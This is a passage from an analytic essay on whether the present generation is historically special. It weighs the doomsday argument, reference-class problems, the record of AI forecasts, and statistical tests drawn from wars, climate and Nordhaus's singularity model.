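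Carter's first version of the argument assumed that population had always grown exponentially, doubling about once a generation. In that case, only about as many people have lived so far as are alive now, and growth would have to stop drastically within a few generations. He then saw from United Nations figures that population had followed von Foerster's hyperbola, on which about the same number of people, around 10 billion, live during each doubling. There have been about ten doublings since our species appeared, which makes 100 billion past lives and suggests roughly 100 billion future ones.

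The astrophysicist Richard Gott made the argument more precise. If we are equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of human lives, the chance of being in the first 1 percent is 1 percent. With n people so far, the chance that more than F will follow is

n / (n + F)

For n = 100 billion, this gives:

| People still to come | Chance of more than this |
|---|---|
| 100 billion | 50% |
| 900 billion | 10% |
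| 9.9 trillion | 1% |
| 10^24 | 1 in 10 trillion |

The argument is not very alarming for people alive today. If world population stays at 8.3 billion and people live for 80 years, there will be about 104 million births a year. At that rate, 100 billion births will take about 960 years, or 32 generations, and the chance that the last birth comes within the next 30 years is about 3 percent. Carter also thinks we are unlikely to be among the last 10 billion people, and notes that a much smaller population could last far longer.

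But the bottom row of the table is a problem for the base-rate argument. MacAskill assumes a future of 10^24 people and uses random sampling to show that we are very unlikely to be the most influential of them. Only about 100 billion people came before us, however, and the same sampling argument makes a future of that size almost impossible given that number. If the future is short, the present century makes up a much larger share of history. In a history of 200 billion people, a century with 10 billion births contains 5 percent of everyone.

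Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* (2019) examines an argument that combines these two ideas. The argument starts from the low prior probability that we are among the most important people who will ever exist. Yet we seem to live at a crucial point in history, which would be less surprising if few people were still to come. Our apparent importance is therefore evidence that humanity will soon go extinct. Harris's *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, adds the alternative that we can't in fact do anything about the risk of extinction. Someone who accepts the low prior can therefore avoid predicting doom by giving up the belief that we are important.

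MacAskill also mentions in his post that our descendants might run many simulations of the most influential period in their past, in which case someone who seems to live in that period is probably in a simulation. He is reluctant to draw this conclusion and prefers the more ordinary explanation that some of the arguments for our importance are weaker than they look.

### The self-indication assumption

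The main way to resist the doomsday argument is to add a second rule, the self-indication assumption. Under this rule, before considering anything else, we should give possible worlds probability in proportion to the number of people in them, on the grounds that you are more likely to exist if more people exist.

Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 10^24, and both seem equally likely on ordinary grounds. The chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in two if the total is the smaller number and one in 10 trillion if it is the larger. The doomsday argument therefore gives a Bayes factor of 5 trillion in favour of the smaller total. But the larger total includes 5 trillion times as many people, so the self-indication assumption favours it by the same factor, which makes the odds even again.

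The self-indication assumption has a consequence that seems implausible. Bostrom imagines a philosopher comparing two theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Under the assumption, the philosopher should be almost certain that the theory with more observers is true, and should tell physicists that they don't need to run an experiment to decide between the two. Ord raises a related objection to MacAskill's even-spread prior, which implies that extinction in the next century is almost impossible because of an assumption about how many people will live afterwards.

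A less drastic response accepts Gott's formula, on which a future ten times as large is about ten times less likely. Futures of every size then contribute equally to the expected number of people, and Ord points out that this makes the total infinite unless the size of the future has an upper limit. A tiny chance of a vast future could therefore still matter a great deal to someone who decides by expected value, although infinite totals are known to be an unreliable guide to action.

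MacAskill accepts the self-indication assumption and says that his argument survives it, because even if a vast future is likely, we still have to ask whether we are among its most influential people. He is right, but the assumption doesn't support spreading influence evenly over history either. Once the two factors have cancelled and we take our place in the sequence as known, we still need the probability that the most influential people in a long history come near its start. We can't get that from random sampling, because it depends on whether events such as extinction and the fixing of values tend to come early, which MacAskill and Ord disputed.

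### MacAskill's later view

MacAskill has since become much more open to the idea that the present is special. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he expected human-level AI sooner than he had before, and he took seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI capabilities increase very rapidly and rapid technological change follows.

The reasons he gave are evidence about AI rather than a different prior. Someone who held his 2019 estimate of 0.1 to 1 percent for this century would need a Bayes factor of about 25 to 250 to reach, say, 20 percent. Someone who started from one in 100 million would need a factor of 25 million. Recent progress in AI could perhaps justify the smaller factors but hardly the larger one, so a person who finds his change of mind reasonable has in practice already given up the astronomically small prior.

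## With which earlier cases should the claim be compared, and how did they turn out?

MacAskill and Ord asked how often a century is pivotal. Many sceptics instead ask how often people were right when they said something decisive was about to happen. People have many times predicted dates for the end of the world and the arrival of thinking machines, and the dates have passed without either. How much these failures count against the claim that the present generation is special depends on which earlier predictions or events we compare it with.

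### One claim, several classes

The logician John Venn pointed out in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that every individual thing has indefinitely many properties and therefore belongs to indefinitely many classes. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 50-year-old woman who smokes and swims every day will live to 80. Suppose also that 60 percent of all women her age will live to 80, as will 40 percent of the smokers among them and 75 percent of the swimmers. The insurer can't tell from these figures what to charge her, even though all three are correct.

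The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. That rules out the class of all women, but it does not help us choose between smokers and swimmers, since neither group contains the other. There may be too few women who both smoke and swim to provide reliable statistics.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of this problem arise for any theory of probability that gives real guidance about what to believe, not just for theories that define probability as a frequency. He proposes treating conditional probability as the basic notion. There is then one probability of reaching 80 given that a person smokes and another given that the person swims, and neither is the "true" one. This removes the contradiction between the two probabilities, but the insurer still has to decide which one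 to act on.

An insurer with a million customers can at least check which groupings predict deaths well. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they cannot solve it for a single case. The claim that the present generation is special is a single case, and it belongs to at least four classes:

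| Class | Record | Rough base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the world will end by a given date | None of those now due came true | 0% |
| Large economic transitions | Farming and industry, in about 10,000 years | 0.6% per generation |
| Forecasts of human-level AI that had come due by 2012 | All 15 in the best-known collection failed | 0% |
| Claims that one's own cause is the most important of all | At most one can be right | At most 0.1%, if 1,000 causes make the claim |

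The two zeros are less informative than they look. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every forecast with an earlier date had to be wrong. The result would have been the same if human-level AI had been due to arrive in 2013. The 15 failures are evidence about the forecasters' judgement, but all they show about AI is that it had not reached human level by 2012. Likewise, the only thing we learn about the world from a thousand failed predictions of its end is that it still exists.

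Start-ups differ from predictions because each one has its own chance of becoming the next Google, so a thousand failures count as a thousand trials. Davidson's prior for AI counts years of research or the effort that went into it, which avoids the mistake of treating each person's prediction as a separate trial.

The rate for economic transitions depends on where we start counting. Hanson lists four in a passage quoted by Yudkowsky, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. On his rough dates:

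| Counting from | Transitions | Generations | Rate per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains, 600 million years ago | 4 | 20 million | 1 in 5 million |
| Humans, 2 million years ago | 3 | 67,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Farming, 10,000 years ago | 2 | 333 | 1 in 167 |
| Industry, 200 years ago | 1 | 7 | 1 in 7 |

These rates differ by a factor of about 700,000, although they all come from the same list. They are also too high, because every period in the table begins with a transition. Leaving out that transition lowers the rate since farming to 1 in 333 and the rate since industry to zero. The shrinking gaps could mean that transitions are becoming more frequent, or they could result from how people choose milestones.

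The fourth class is the vaguest. Karnofsky notes that many people, now and throughout history, have said that their issue is hugely important, often with global or even galaxy-wide stakes, and he says that most of them must be wrong. That follows if each of them claims to have the *most* important cause, but not if they claim only that their cause is very important, because many such claims can be true together. For example, the people who wanted to eradicate smallpox and those who wanted to abolish slavery were all right that their causes were very important.

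Early warnings about AI may belong with these. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls meeting people who went on to stake their careers on AI becoming enormously important. He thought this was a poor choice, and now thinks it turned out better than he had ever imagined. This is some evidence that those people had good judgement, but it is weaker than it seems, because such essays are rarely about people who devoted their careers to a technology that came to nothing. Being right that AI would be important is also a much smaller achievement than being right that it makes this the decisive generation.

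Karnofsky would ask whether the claim has better arguments or more trustworthy people behind it than other claims of its kind. He adds that anyone who has read that far into his series is in a good position to judge. Such readers know the arguments, but people who found the series unconvincing are more likely to have stopped reading. Comparing arguments also requires looking at their details, which a base rate was meant to avoid relying on.

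### The dispute over the outside view

Taking the outside view means judging a case by how similar cases turned out, without considering its details. The best evidence for this approach comes from planning. People who use a project's individual steps to estimate how long it will take are usually too optimistic, and they do better if they look up how long similar projects took.

Hanson applies the method to the whole of history when he forecasts another transition to faster growth. He expects people to justify ignoring the pattern by saying that the next transition is an exception. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, he compares this to the claim that the old rules did not apply to the "new dotcom economy".

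The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that the method gives opposite answers to people who choose different reference classes. One commenter put belief in an intelligence explosion in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", and alleged that such beliefs had a 0 percent success rate. Hanson put much the same event in a class whose members had all happened. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis" and suspects that people search for a class that supports the answer they already wanted. He accepts that the outside view is excellent for predicting how long Christmas shopping will take, since one Christmas is much like another. But no past event resembles the arrival of superhuman AI that closely.

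Hanson's forecasts show how much the choice of reference class matters. In 2000 he concluded from the record of growth that very large changes were likely within a century. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that he expected AI to be at least a century away, and perhaps several, based partly on an outside view of AI research. Both forecasts could be true if something other than AI causes the next transition. But taken separately, they give very different impressions of how special the coming decades are.

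Daniel Kokotajlo thinks that the term "outside view" has become harmful. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, he lists at least eight things that people call the outside view, including extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20 percent of uses involve a reference class. He worries that people give the other methods unearned authority because reference classes have a good record in forecasting tournaments. Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines appears both on this list and on his list of things that people call the *inside* view.

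Kokotajlo also quotes someone who said that we have to rely on the outside view because nobody has ever seen AI take off. He thinks this is backwards, because we could predict the next takeoff from the statistics of earlier ones if we had seen many, but we have seen none.

One reviewer of Kokotajlo's post replied that people misuse the words "truth" and "entropy" too, and nobody proposes to give those up. Another reader still found the distinction useful, because outside arguments are based on patterns and inside arguments on mechanisms. This fairly describes what went wrong with von Foerster's forecast, which followed a pattern and left out why people have children. But Kokotajlo's advice to avoid the term "outside view" would help here, because "world population has followed a hyperbola" and "people who predict doomsday are always wrong" are both outside views, and in 1960 they supported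 opposite conclusions.

*The Outside View isn't magic* suggests comparing a prediction with similar ones for a more limited purpose, to find out whether a model has left something out or its users share a bias. Experience tends to correct omissions, because forecasters see where their models fail and improve them, but it rarely removes shared biases. Looking for such a bias seems the most promising use of the record of past claims. The record can't give us a reliable probability, but it can show whether people tend to believe that they live at a decisive time, regardless of when they live.

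### Did other generations think that they were special?

In 1974 Jib Fowles, writing in the journal *Futures*, named this tendency "chronocentrism", the belief that one's own times are paramount and that other periods pale beside them. History Ireland's *Past, Present and Future* criticizes a similar "overwhelming inclination" to declare the significance of the present too soon.

It is easy to find people in the past who believed they were living in the end times. The followers of the American preacher William Miller, for example, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 39 percent of American adults said that humanity is living in the end times. We can't estimate from one recent survey of one country and a few famous prophets how many people believed this in 1600. Still, the belief has clearly been common in times that were not the last.

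To see what follows, suppose that one generation in 100 is pivotal. Suppose also that prominent people always call a pivotal time decisive, and that they say the same in 90 percent of ordinary generations. The Bayes factor of hearing the claim is then

1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.1

and the probability that the time is pivotal rises from 1 percent to 1.1 percent. Out of 100 generations, about 90 hear the claim, and it is true for one of them.

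The same arithmetic shows that people are wrong to treat the failed predictions as a refutation. If prominent people would call the present decisive whether or not it was, their doing so leaves the probability at about 1 percent rather than lowering it. The record of false alarms shows that we should ignore the alarm itself and look at the other evidence.

The claim is evidence that a generation is pivotal only if people make it less often in ordinary generations. If they made it in 5 percent of ordinary generations and 50 percent of pivotal ones, the Bayes factor would be 10, and the probability that a generation making the claim is pivotal would rise from 1 percent to about 9 percent. So a prediction deserves more attention if it comes from people who would not have made it fifty years ago, and it provides almost no evidence if it comes from someone who has made it throughout a long career.

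The false alarms are also hard to count because some claims are hard to check, even in hindsight. We know that Miller was wrong, because the world did not end. But someone who said in 1780 that Britain was at a turning point in history may have been right. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) found that many old forecasts are too imprecise to score, and "this is a decisive time" is far less precise than most. We therefore can't apply the failure rate of predictions with dates to claims that a time is pivotal, and nobody knows how often those claims fail.

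### What did early AI researchers expect?

Forecasts of human-level AI are a better test of bias, because many of them have dates and some of the dates have passed. Working for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources and found only one period, from 1956 to 1973, that partly fits the usual story that researchers have been promising such machines "just around the corner" ever since the field began.

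Some of the founders of artificial intelligence were too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for a computer to beat the reigning champion in a match. In 1967 Marvin Minsky was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he expected an intelligence explosion in 1978. By 1970 he was predicting an "ultraintelligent machine" for about 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1962 and 1970 his date moved 16 years later, so the time left grew from 16 years to 24.

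Other famous examples are less clear. Simon also wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in jobs that involve rough terrain, unusual problems or dealing with others face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, but Minsky vehemently denied saying it. The article did contain errors, such as giving Alan Turing's first name as Ronald and describing a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor as fit to explore the moon alone.

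The first survey of the field is more reassuring. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists said when they expected machines with adult human intelligence:

| Time from 1972 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

Interpolation puts the median at about 2014. That was probably too early, but it was hardly "just around the corner", and the largest group expected to wait until after 2022. Vocal optimists such as Simon and Minsky were evidently not typical. Muehlhauser notes that most early publications on AI give no timetable, and that sceptics may have had less reason to publish one.

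After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might come soon. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that copied a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. One program configured orders for a computer company and saved it an estimated $40 million a year. When senior researchers warned in 1984 that the boom could end in an "AI winter", they were worried about repeating the mistakes of the 1960s.

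The history of AI contains one period of overconfidence about human-level machines, and the second boom should not count as another. Karnofsky concludes that this record is no reason to demand much stronger evidence for careful estimates today. That seems right as far as the number of failures goes, but even one such failure shows that able people working on AI can misjudge its difficulty by decades. Muehlhauser thinks that in 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave roughly the right reasons why the methods of the time would not be enough. The researchers mostly ignored or misrepresented him.

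Errors in the other direction, like those Todd found, are more recent. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, reports that language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. Anyone correcting today's forecasts for past errors therefore has to decide which errors to correct for, because the mistakes of the 1960s suggest later dates while those of the 2020s suggest earlier ones.

### Do forecasters expect AI within their own lifetimes?

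A more specific suspicion is that people predict that exciting technologies will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to benefit them. Kevin Kelly called this the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. She compared each date with the year the predictor would turn seventy, and the two matched every time, but nobody kept the data.

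If this law held for AI, it would undermine many of the forecasts that suggest the present generation is special, because the dates would depend on the forecasters' ages and not on AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested it on 95 dated predictions, the earliest from the 1950s. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of these predictions. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 percent, put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

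If the predictions had been spread evenly over the 60 years around each forecaster's expected death, about 17 percent, or nine out of 55, would have fallen there by chance. The actual count was three higher, which is no evidence of a law.

AI Impacts also tested the law by correlating forecasters' ages with the number of years they predicted until AI. If everyone expected AI at the end of their own life, each extra year of age would shorten the prediction by a year, and the correlation would be close to −1. It was −0.017, practically zero.

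A weaker version of the suspicion is that people predict AI will arrive within their lifetimes, but not necessarily near the end. Sotala checked this too, assuming that everyone lives to 80, and found that 31 of 65 predictions fell within the forecaster's lifetime. If forecasters' wish to see AI for themselves had shaped their predictions, that number should have been higher. AI Impacts points out that the Maes-Garreau law could still hold for mind uploading, which might save a person from death in a way that human-level AI would not.

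### Always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for a different pattern, that AI is always predicted to be 15 to 25 years away. Of their 95 predictions, 34 put it between 16 and 25 years ahead. A date that far off makes the work seem relevant but is unlikely to embarrass the forecaster soon. The 15 predictions that had already failed were spread over a similar range of distances, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer predictions had the same biases.

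They also reported that experts and non-experts gave nearly identical answers, and people often cite their paper for this result. It is a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the public data did not record who was an expert. The column that the two researchers seem to have used recorded whether a prediction *relied on* expert authority. Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again:

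| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, though they are small. People who work on general AI expect it soonest, but the table doesn't show why. They may know more about it, or people who expect it soon may be more likely to choose it as a career.

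Selection also affects who makes public predictions. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares the collection with surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys gave dates about a decade later than the public statements, and the rest roughly agreed with them. People with something exciting to say seem more likely to say it unprompted. The collection is also not very diverse. Muehlhauser traces about 70 percent of the predictions to three sources: the early AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews.

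In the version of the collection that AI Impacts cleaned up, the median prediction puts AI 30 years ahead, or about one generation. The year of a prediction had little to do with how far ahead its date was (a correlation of 0.13). If forecasters in any decade would have named a date about a generation away, such a date is no evidence that *this* generation is the one that will see AI. But most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another, so the collection can't show that forecasters in every period do this. The six predictions made before 1980 were all shorter than the median. If each had an even chance of that, all six would fall below the median only 1.6 percent of the time (1/2 to the sixth power).

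The median forecast in the AI Impacts surveys has dropped by more than half, to 18 years away. It would not have changed if forecasters always said "twenty years" out of habit. But 18 years is within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found so popular, so the next few surveys will be a better test. If AI has not arrived by 2034 and the median is still about 18 years away, the suspicion that forecasters are just repeating a habit will look well founded.

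### Would anyone be left to record a success?

Anyone alive to check earlier predictions of human extinction will find that none came true, however dangerous the world has been. Several writers have argued that this makes history a misleading guide to the risk of extinction. They call the catastrophes that we could not have observed an "anthropic shadow", and compare the effect to survivorship bias, the mistake of judging an investment strategy only by the funds that are still in business.

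The philosopher Teruji Thomas denies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that our inability to observe our own extinction biases the historical record in this way. A simple case shows why one might agree with him. One of two surgeons will operate on a patient, and she does not know which. One loses half of his patients and the other loses one in 100. If she wakes up, she should think it more likely that she had the safer surgeon. The Bayes factor is 0.99/0.5, or about 2, so even odds become a probability of 66 percent. She could not have observed her own death, but her survival is still evidence because it was more probable with the safer surgeon.

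A journalist who interviews only patients in the recovery ward is in a different position. Everyone she meets has survived, whichever surgeon operated, so she can't learn anything about the surgeons from the patients' survival. Believers in the anthropic shadow treat us like the journalist, while their critics treat us like the patient. The critics seem to have the better case when we ask about our own history, since nobody selected our planet from a collection of survivors. Anyone who thinks we should reason as if we had been picked at random from all the observers in the universe may answer differently, which brings back the dispute about sampling assumptions.

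By the patient's reasoning, our survival is evidence against high risks in the past, as Ord assumed when he estimated the chance of extinction per century from the record. But it is evidence only about dangers that existed then, so we can learn a good deal from two thousand centuries of survival about the risk from volcanoes and asteroids, but very little about the risk from engineered viruses or AI.

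Survivorship does not explain most of the failed prophecies. Miller's followers expected to witness Christ's return in 1844, and many people would have survived most of the famines and wars that others have predicted. People would have been alive to see those predictions come true, so their failures are ordinary evidence that the people who made them were wrong.

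## What would the data have to show?

Suppose we accept Karnofsky's prior of 1 in 1,000 for this being the century in which people settle the long-run future. Raising it to 20 percent means moving the odds from 1 to 999 to 1 to 4, which takes a Bayes factor of 999/4, or about 250. Reaching 50 percent takes a factor of 999. The required factor depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior probability | Factor needed for 20% | Factor needed for 50% |
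|---|---|---|
| 5% (Ord, for a century) | 5 | 19 |
| 1 in 1,000 (Karnofsky, for a century) | 250 | 999 |
| 1 in 3,300 (the same prior, for a generation) | 825 | 3,299 |
| 1 in a million (MacAskill, for a century) | 250,000 | 1 million |

A factor of 250 is demanding but not absurd. Five independent results, each with a factor of 3 like MacAskill's clinical trial, would together give a factor of 3^5 = 243 and raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to almost 20 percent. But the factors can be multiplied this way only if the results are independent, and forecasts of the same event often are not.

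### Five forecasts from one trend

Imagine that five forecasters look at the same published trend in AI. If a turning point is near, there is a 90 percent chance that the trend looks steep, and if not, a 30 percent chance. A forecaster who sees a steep trend predicts an early date 90 percent of the time, and one who sees a shallow trend does so 10 percent of the time. A single early prediction then has a Bayes factor of

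(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.82/0.34 ≈ 2.4

If all five predict an early date, multiplying their factors gives about 82. The correct factor is

(0.9 × 0.9^5 + 0.1 × 0.1^5) / (0.3 × 0.9^5 + 0.7 × 0.1^5) ≈ 3

Even five hundred forecasters could not raise the factor above 3, because their predictions can show only that the trend is steep, and a steep trend has a factor of 0.9/0.3 = 3. From a starting probability of 1 in 1,000, the multiplied factors give 7.6 percent and the correct factor gives 0.3 percent. Real forecasters also have their own evidence, so a second forecast usually adds something, but less than its full factor.

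### Four requirements

A trend can have a large Bayes factor only if it would probably have looked different had the claim been false. We can check this with four requirements. The forecaster should state the outcome and its threshold in advance. The method should not single out other generations when we apply it to earlier dates. The curve should predict new data, not used to fit it, better than rival curves do. And a known mechanism should explain why the trend will continue until it reaches the threshold.

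An example shows why the threshold has to come first. Suppose a country's annual growth is normally distributed around 3 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and a forecaster claims that growth above 6 percent would mark a new era. An ordinary year has a 2.3 percent chance of such growth. Assume that a new era would be certain to bring it. If the forecaster names the year 2040 beforehand and growth that year exceeds 6 percent, the Bayes factor for a new era is 1/0.023, or about 44. If the forecaster instead waits for any such year in the next 30, there is a 50 percent chance of getting one by luck, and the factor falls to 2.

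When we apply a method to earlier dates, we should count its false alarms. Suppose a method indicates a turning point for the present generation, but also for 5 of 20 earlier generations, none of which had one. Even if the method detects every real turning point, a positive result has a factor of only 1/(5/20) = 4. For a factor of 250, the method could give only one false alarm in 250 generations, or 7,500 years.

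Nobody could verify such a low false-alarm rate. Figures for population and output are reasonably good for only about the last ten generations. If the method raised no false alarm in any of them, Laplace's rule of succession still puts the chance of one in the next generation at 1/12. An alarm would then raise a probability of 1 in 1,000 by a factor of 12, to 1.2 percent. Backdated forecasts can discredit a method, as they did the population hyperbola, but even a perfect record gives far less evidence than we need.

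Comparing rival curves on new data can be much more powerful. In this invented series, a forecaster fits two curves to the first three values:

| Year | Measured | Hyperbola | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 1.37 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 60 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 90 | 2.90 | 4.00 | 2.83 |

Both curves pass within 3 percent of every value up to year 60, so the early data cannot distinguish them. The hyperbola's singularity date is year 120. If measurements are typically off by 10 percent, the value for year 90 alone favours the exponential by a factor of about 170. A value of 4.00 for that year would have favoured the hyperbola by a factor of about 400, but it would not have shown that growth continues to accelerate after year 90.

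A forecast also needs a mechanism, because a trend's fit to past data doesn't show whether the trend will continue. If a boy who is 140 cm tall at the age of ten kept growing 6 cm a year, he would be 3 metres tall before he turned 37. His past measurements fit a straight line very well, and nobody could tell from them that he will stop growing. We know he will because we know how bones mature.

### Wars and temperatures

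Other claims about the present show how hard these requirements are to meet. There have been few large wars between states since 1945, and many people believe that something fundamental changed. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset asked whether this "long peace" departs from the earlier record.

Clauset restates the test in a later chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), using 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003. A war counts as large if it is among the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. A large war began every 2.7 years on average between 1914 and 1939, but only every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003, when there were five.

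Clauset created artificial histories in which nothing ever changes. He kept the years in which wars began and gave each war a size drawn at random from the actual sizes. Of these histories, 62 percent contained a stretch of 64 years with as few large wars as the long peace. So even if a real change was certain to produce such a peace, the Bayes factor in favor of a change is at most 1/0.62, or about 1.6.

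A more naive calculation makes the peace look more surprising. At the average rate for the whole record, we would expect about 8.5 large wars in 64 years. If wars start independently, the chance of five or fewer is about 15 percent. But this figure is valid only for a period chosen in advance, and people noticed the long peace after it had happened.

Clauset then estimated how long the peace would have to last to become statistically significant at the usual 95 percent standard. If large wars continue at the post-war rate, it would take about 100 years from 2003. Having no large wars at all after 2003 would shorten the wait by only a few decades. So if the world did become more peaceful in 1945, practically nobody who was alive then will live to see this test confirm it.

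Failing the test does not show that nothing changed. Clauset says a change is possible but cannot have been dramatic. He also counts wars between any states, so he does not settle whether the great powers have become less likely to fight each other.

Climate research supports a claim about the present much more strongly. In *No evidence for globally coherent warm and cold periods*, Neukom, Steiger and colleagues (2019) reconstructed temperatures for the past 2,000 years and found that the warmest period fell in the twentieth century over more than 98 percent of the globe.

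With 20 centuries and no trend, we would expect the twentieth to hold the record over about 5 percent of the globe. The chance that it holds the record nearly everywhere depends on how closely regions vary together. If the whole world always warmed and cooled together, the chance would be 1 in 20. If the world consisted of ten regions that varied independently, the chance would be 1 in 20^10, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

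Before industrialisation, regional temperatures varied largely separately. The coldest part of the "Little Ice Age" came in the fifteenth century in the central and eastern Pacific, in the seventeenth in northwestern Europe, and in the mid-nineteenth in most other regions. Mark Fischetti, in Scientific American, dates the medieval warm period to the 900s in the Pacific, the 1000s in North America and the 1200s in central South America. The chance of a worldwide record without a trend must therefore be far below 1 in 20, but it is still far above 1 in 10 trillion because temperatures in neighbouring regions are closely linked.

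The climate claim meets the requirements well. The same method does not wrongly single out earlier centuries as special, and it shows that two episodes once thought to be worldwide were not. Random variability, the rival explanation, accounts for the earlier pattern but not the recent one. Physicists had also worked out the mechanism, the warming effect of greenhouse gases, long before anyone made these reconstructions.

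The agreement between reconstructions is less impressive because they all come from one team and one data set. The research network PAGES (2019) estimated global average temperature by seven statistical methods. This guards against a mistake in any single method, but an error in the data could affect all seven results.

The claim about war is harder to support than the claim about climate because it concerns the underlying chance of rare events. There were only 24 large wars in 181 years, and the deadliest killed over 600 times as many soldiers as the smallest. Temperatures vary much less, and researchers can estimate them for many places and dates. The climate claim is also about the past, so it does not imply that the twentieth century will keep its record. The mechanism behind the warming gives us good reason to expect that it won't.

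### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus applies a similar approach to the idea that computers and AI will soon make economic growth explode. He defines the singularity as the time when growth exceeds 20 percent a year, then works out what the economy should look like as that time approaches.

His mechanism depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, especially labour, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, information technology takes a growing share of production as it improves. The economy increasingly consists of computers that help to make more computers, and growth accelerates without limit. If the elasticity is below 1, the scarce inputs hold growth back, and better computers eventually make little difference. In a simulation with an elasticity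 of 1.25, a fixed supply of labour and technology that improves by 10 percent a year, growth explodes after about 70 years.

Nordhaus first tested whether consumers were spending a rising share of their money on goods that were rapidly getting cheaper, which would raise average growth. He compared prices and spending in 89 categories from 1929 to 2012 and found that spending had shifted slightly away from such goods, slowing the growth of consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology did take a growing share of spending as its price fell, but he found no consistent pattern across the individual products. In his model, consumers' choices could not produce a singularity anyway.

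He then made six tests of production, all with data for the United States:

| Test | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can capital easily replace labour? | Earlier studies and recent data | Ambiguous: the elasticity is close to 1 |
| Is productivity growth rising? | 1890–2014 | No: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | 1948–2015 | Yes: by about 0.5 points a year since 2000 |
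| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | Since 1960 | No: the ratio has slowly fallen |
| Is information technology a rising share of capital? | 1960–2012 | Yes, though the share of computers fell recently |
| Do the statistics miss gains from information technology in other industries? | To 2014 | No sign of a broad rise in productivity there |

In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent when capital's share of income reaches 80 percent. If the share keeps rising as it has since 2000, it will get there around 2100, give or take 20 years. The growing share of information technology points to a date more than a century away, and Nordhaus concludes that the singularity is not near.

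*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, counts four of the six predictions as rejected. That is slightly too harsh, because one of the four is ambiguous in Nordhaus's 2017 version.

Nordhaus meets two of the requirements better than most forecasters of a singularity. He states the threshold, and his mechanism has consequences that anyone can check. His results are good evidence that no explosion was under way by 2014, but much weaker evidence about the middle of this century, because national figures may give only a few years' warning. He also gets his dates by extending steady trends, although his model predicts acceleration. If the model is right, the singularity could arrive well before 2100.

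### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Researchers have since looked for acceleration in the development of AI, where it should appear before it reaches national statistics. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether better AI could speed up AI research so much that progress would keep getting faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

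In their model, this happens if the product of three effects is greater than 1:

(effect of research on algorithms) × (effect of AI's capabilities on research) × (effect of algorithms on AI's capabilities) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. The economists estimate that the efficiency of algorithms has roughly tripled each year, so each year developers need about a third as much computing power for the same result. The inputs to research have also roughly tripled, so the first effect is about ln 3/ln 3 = 1.

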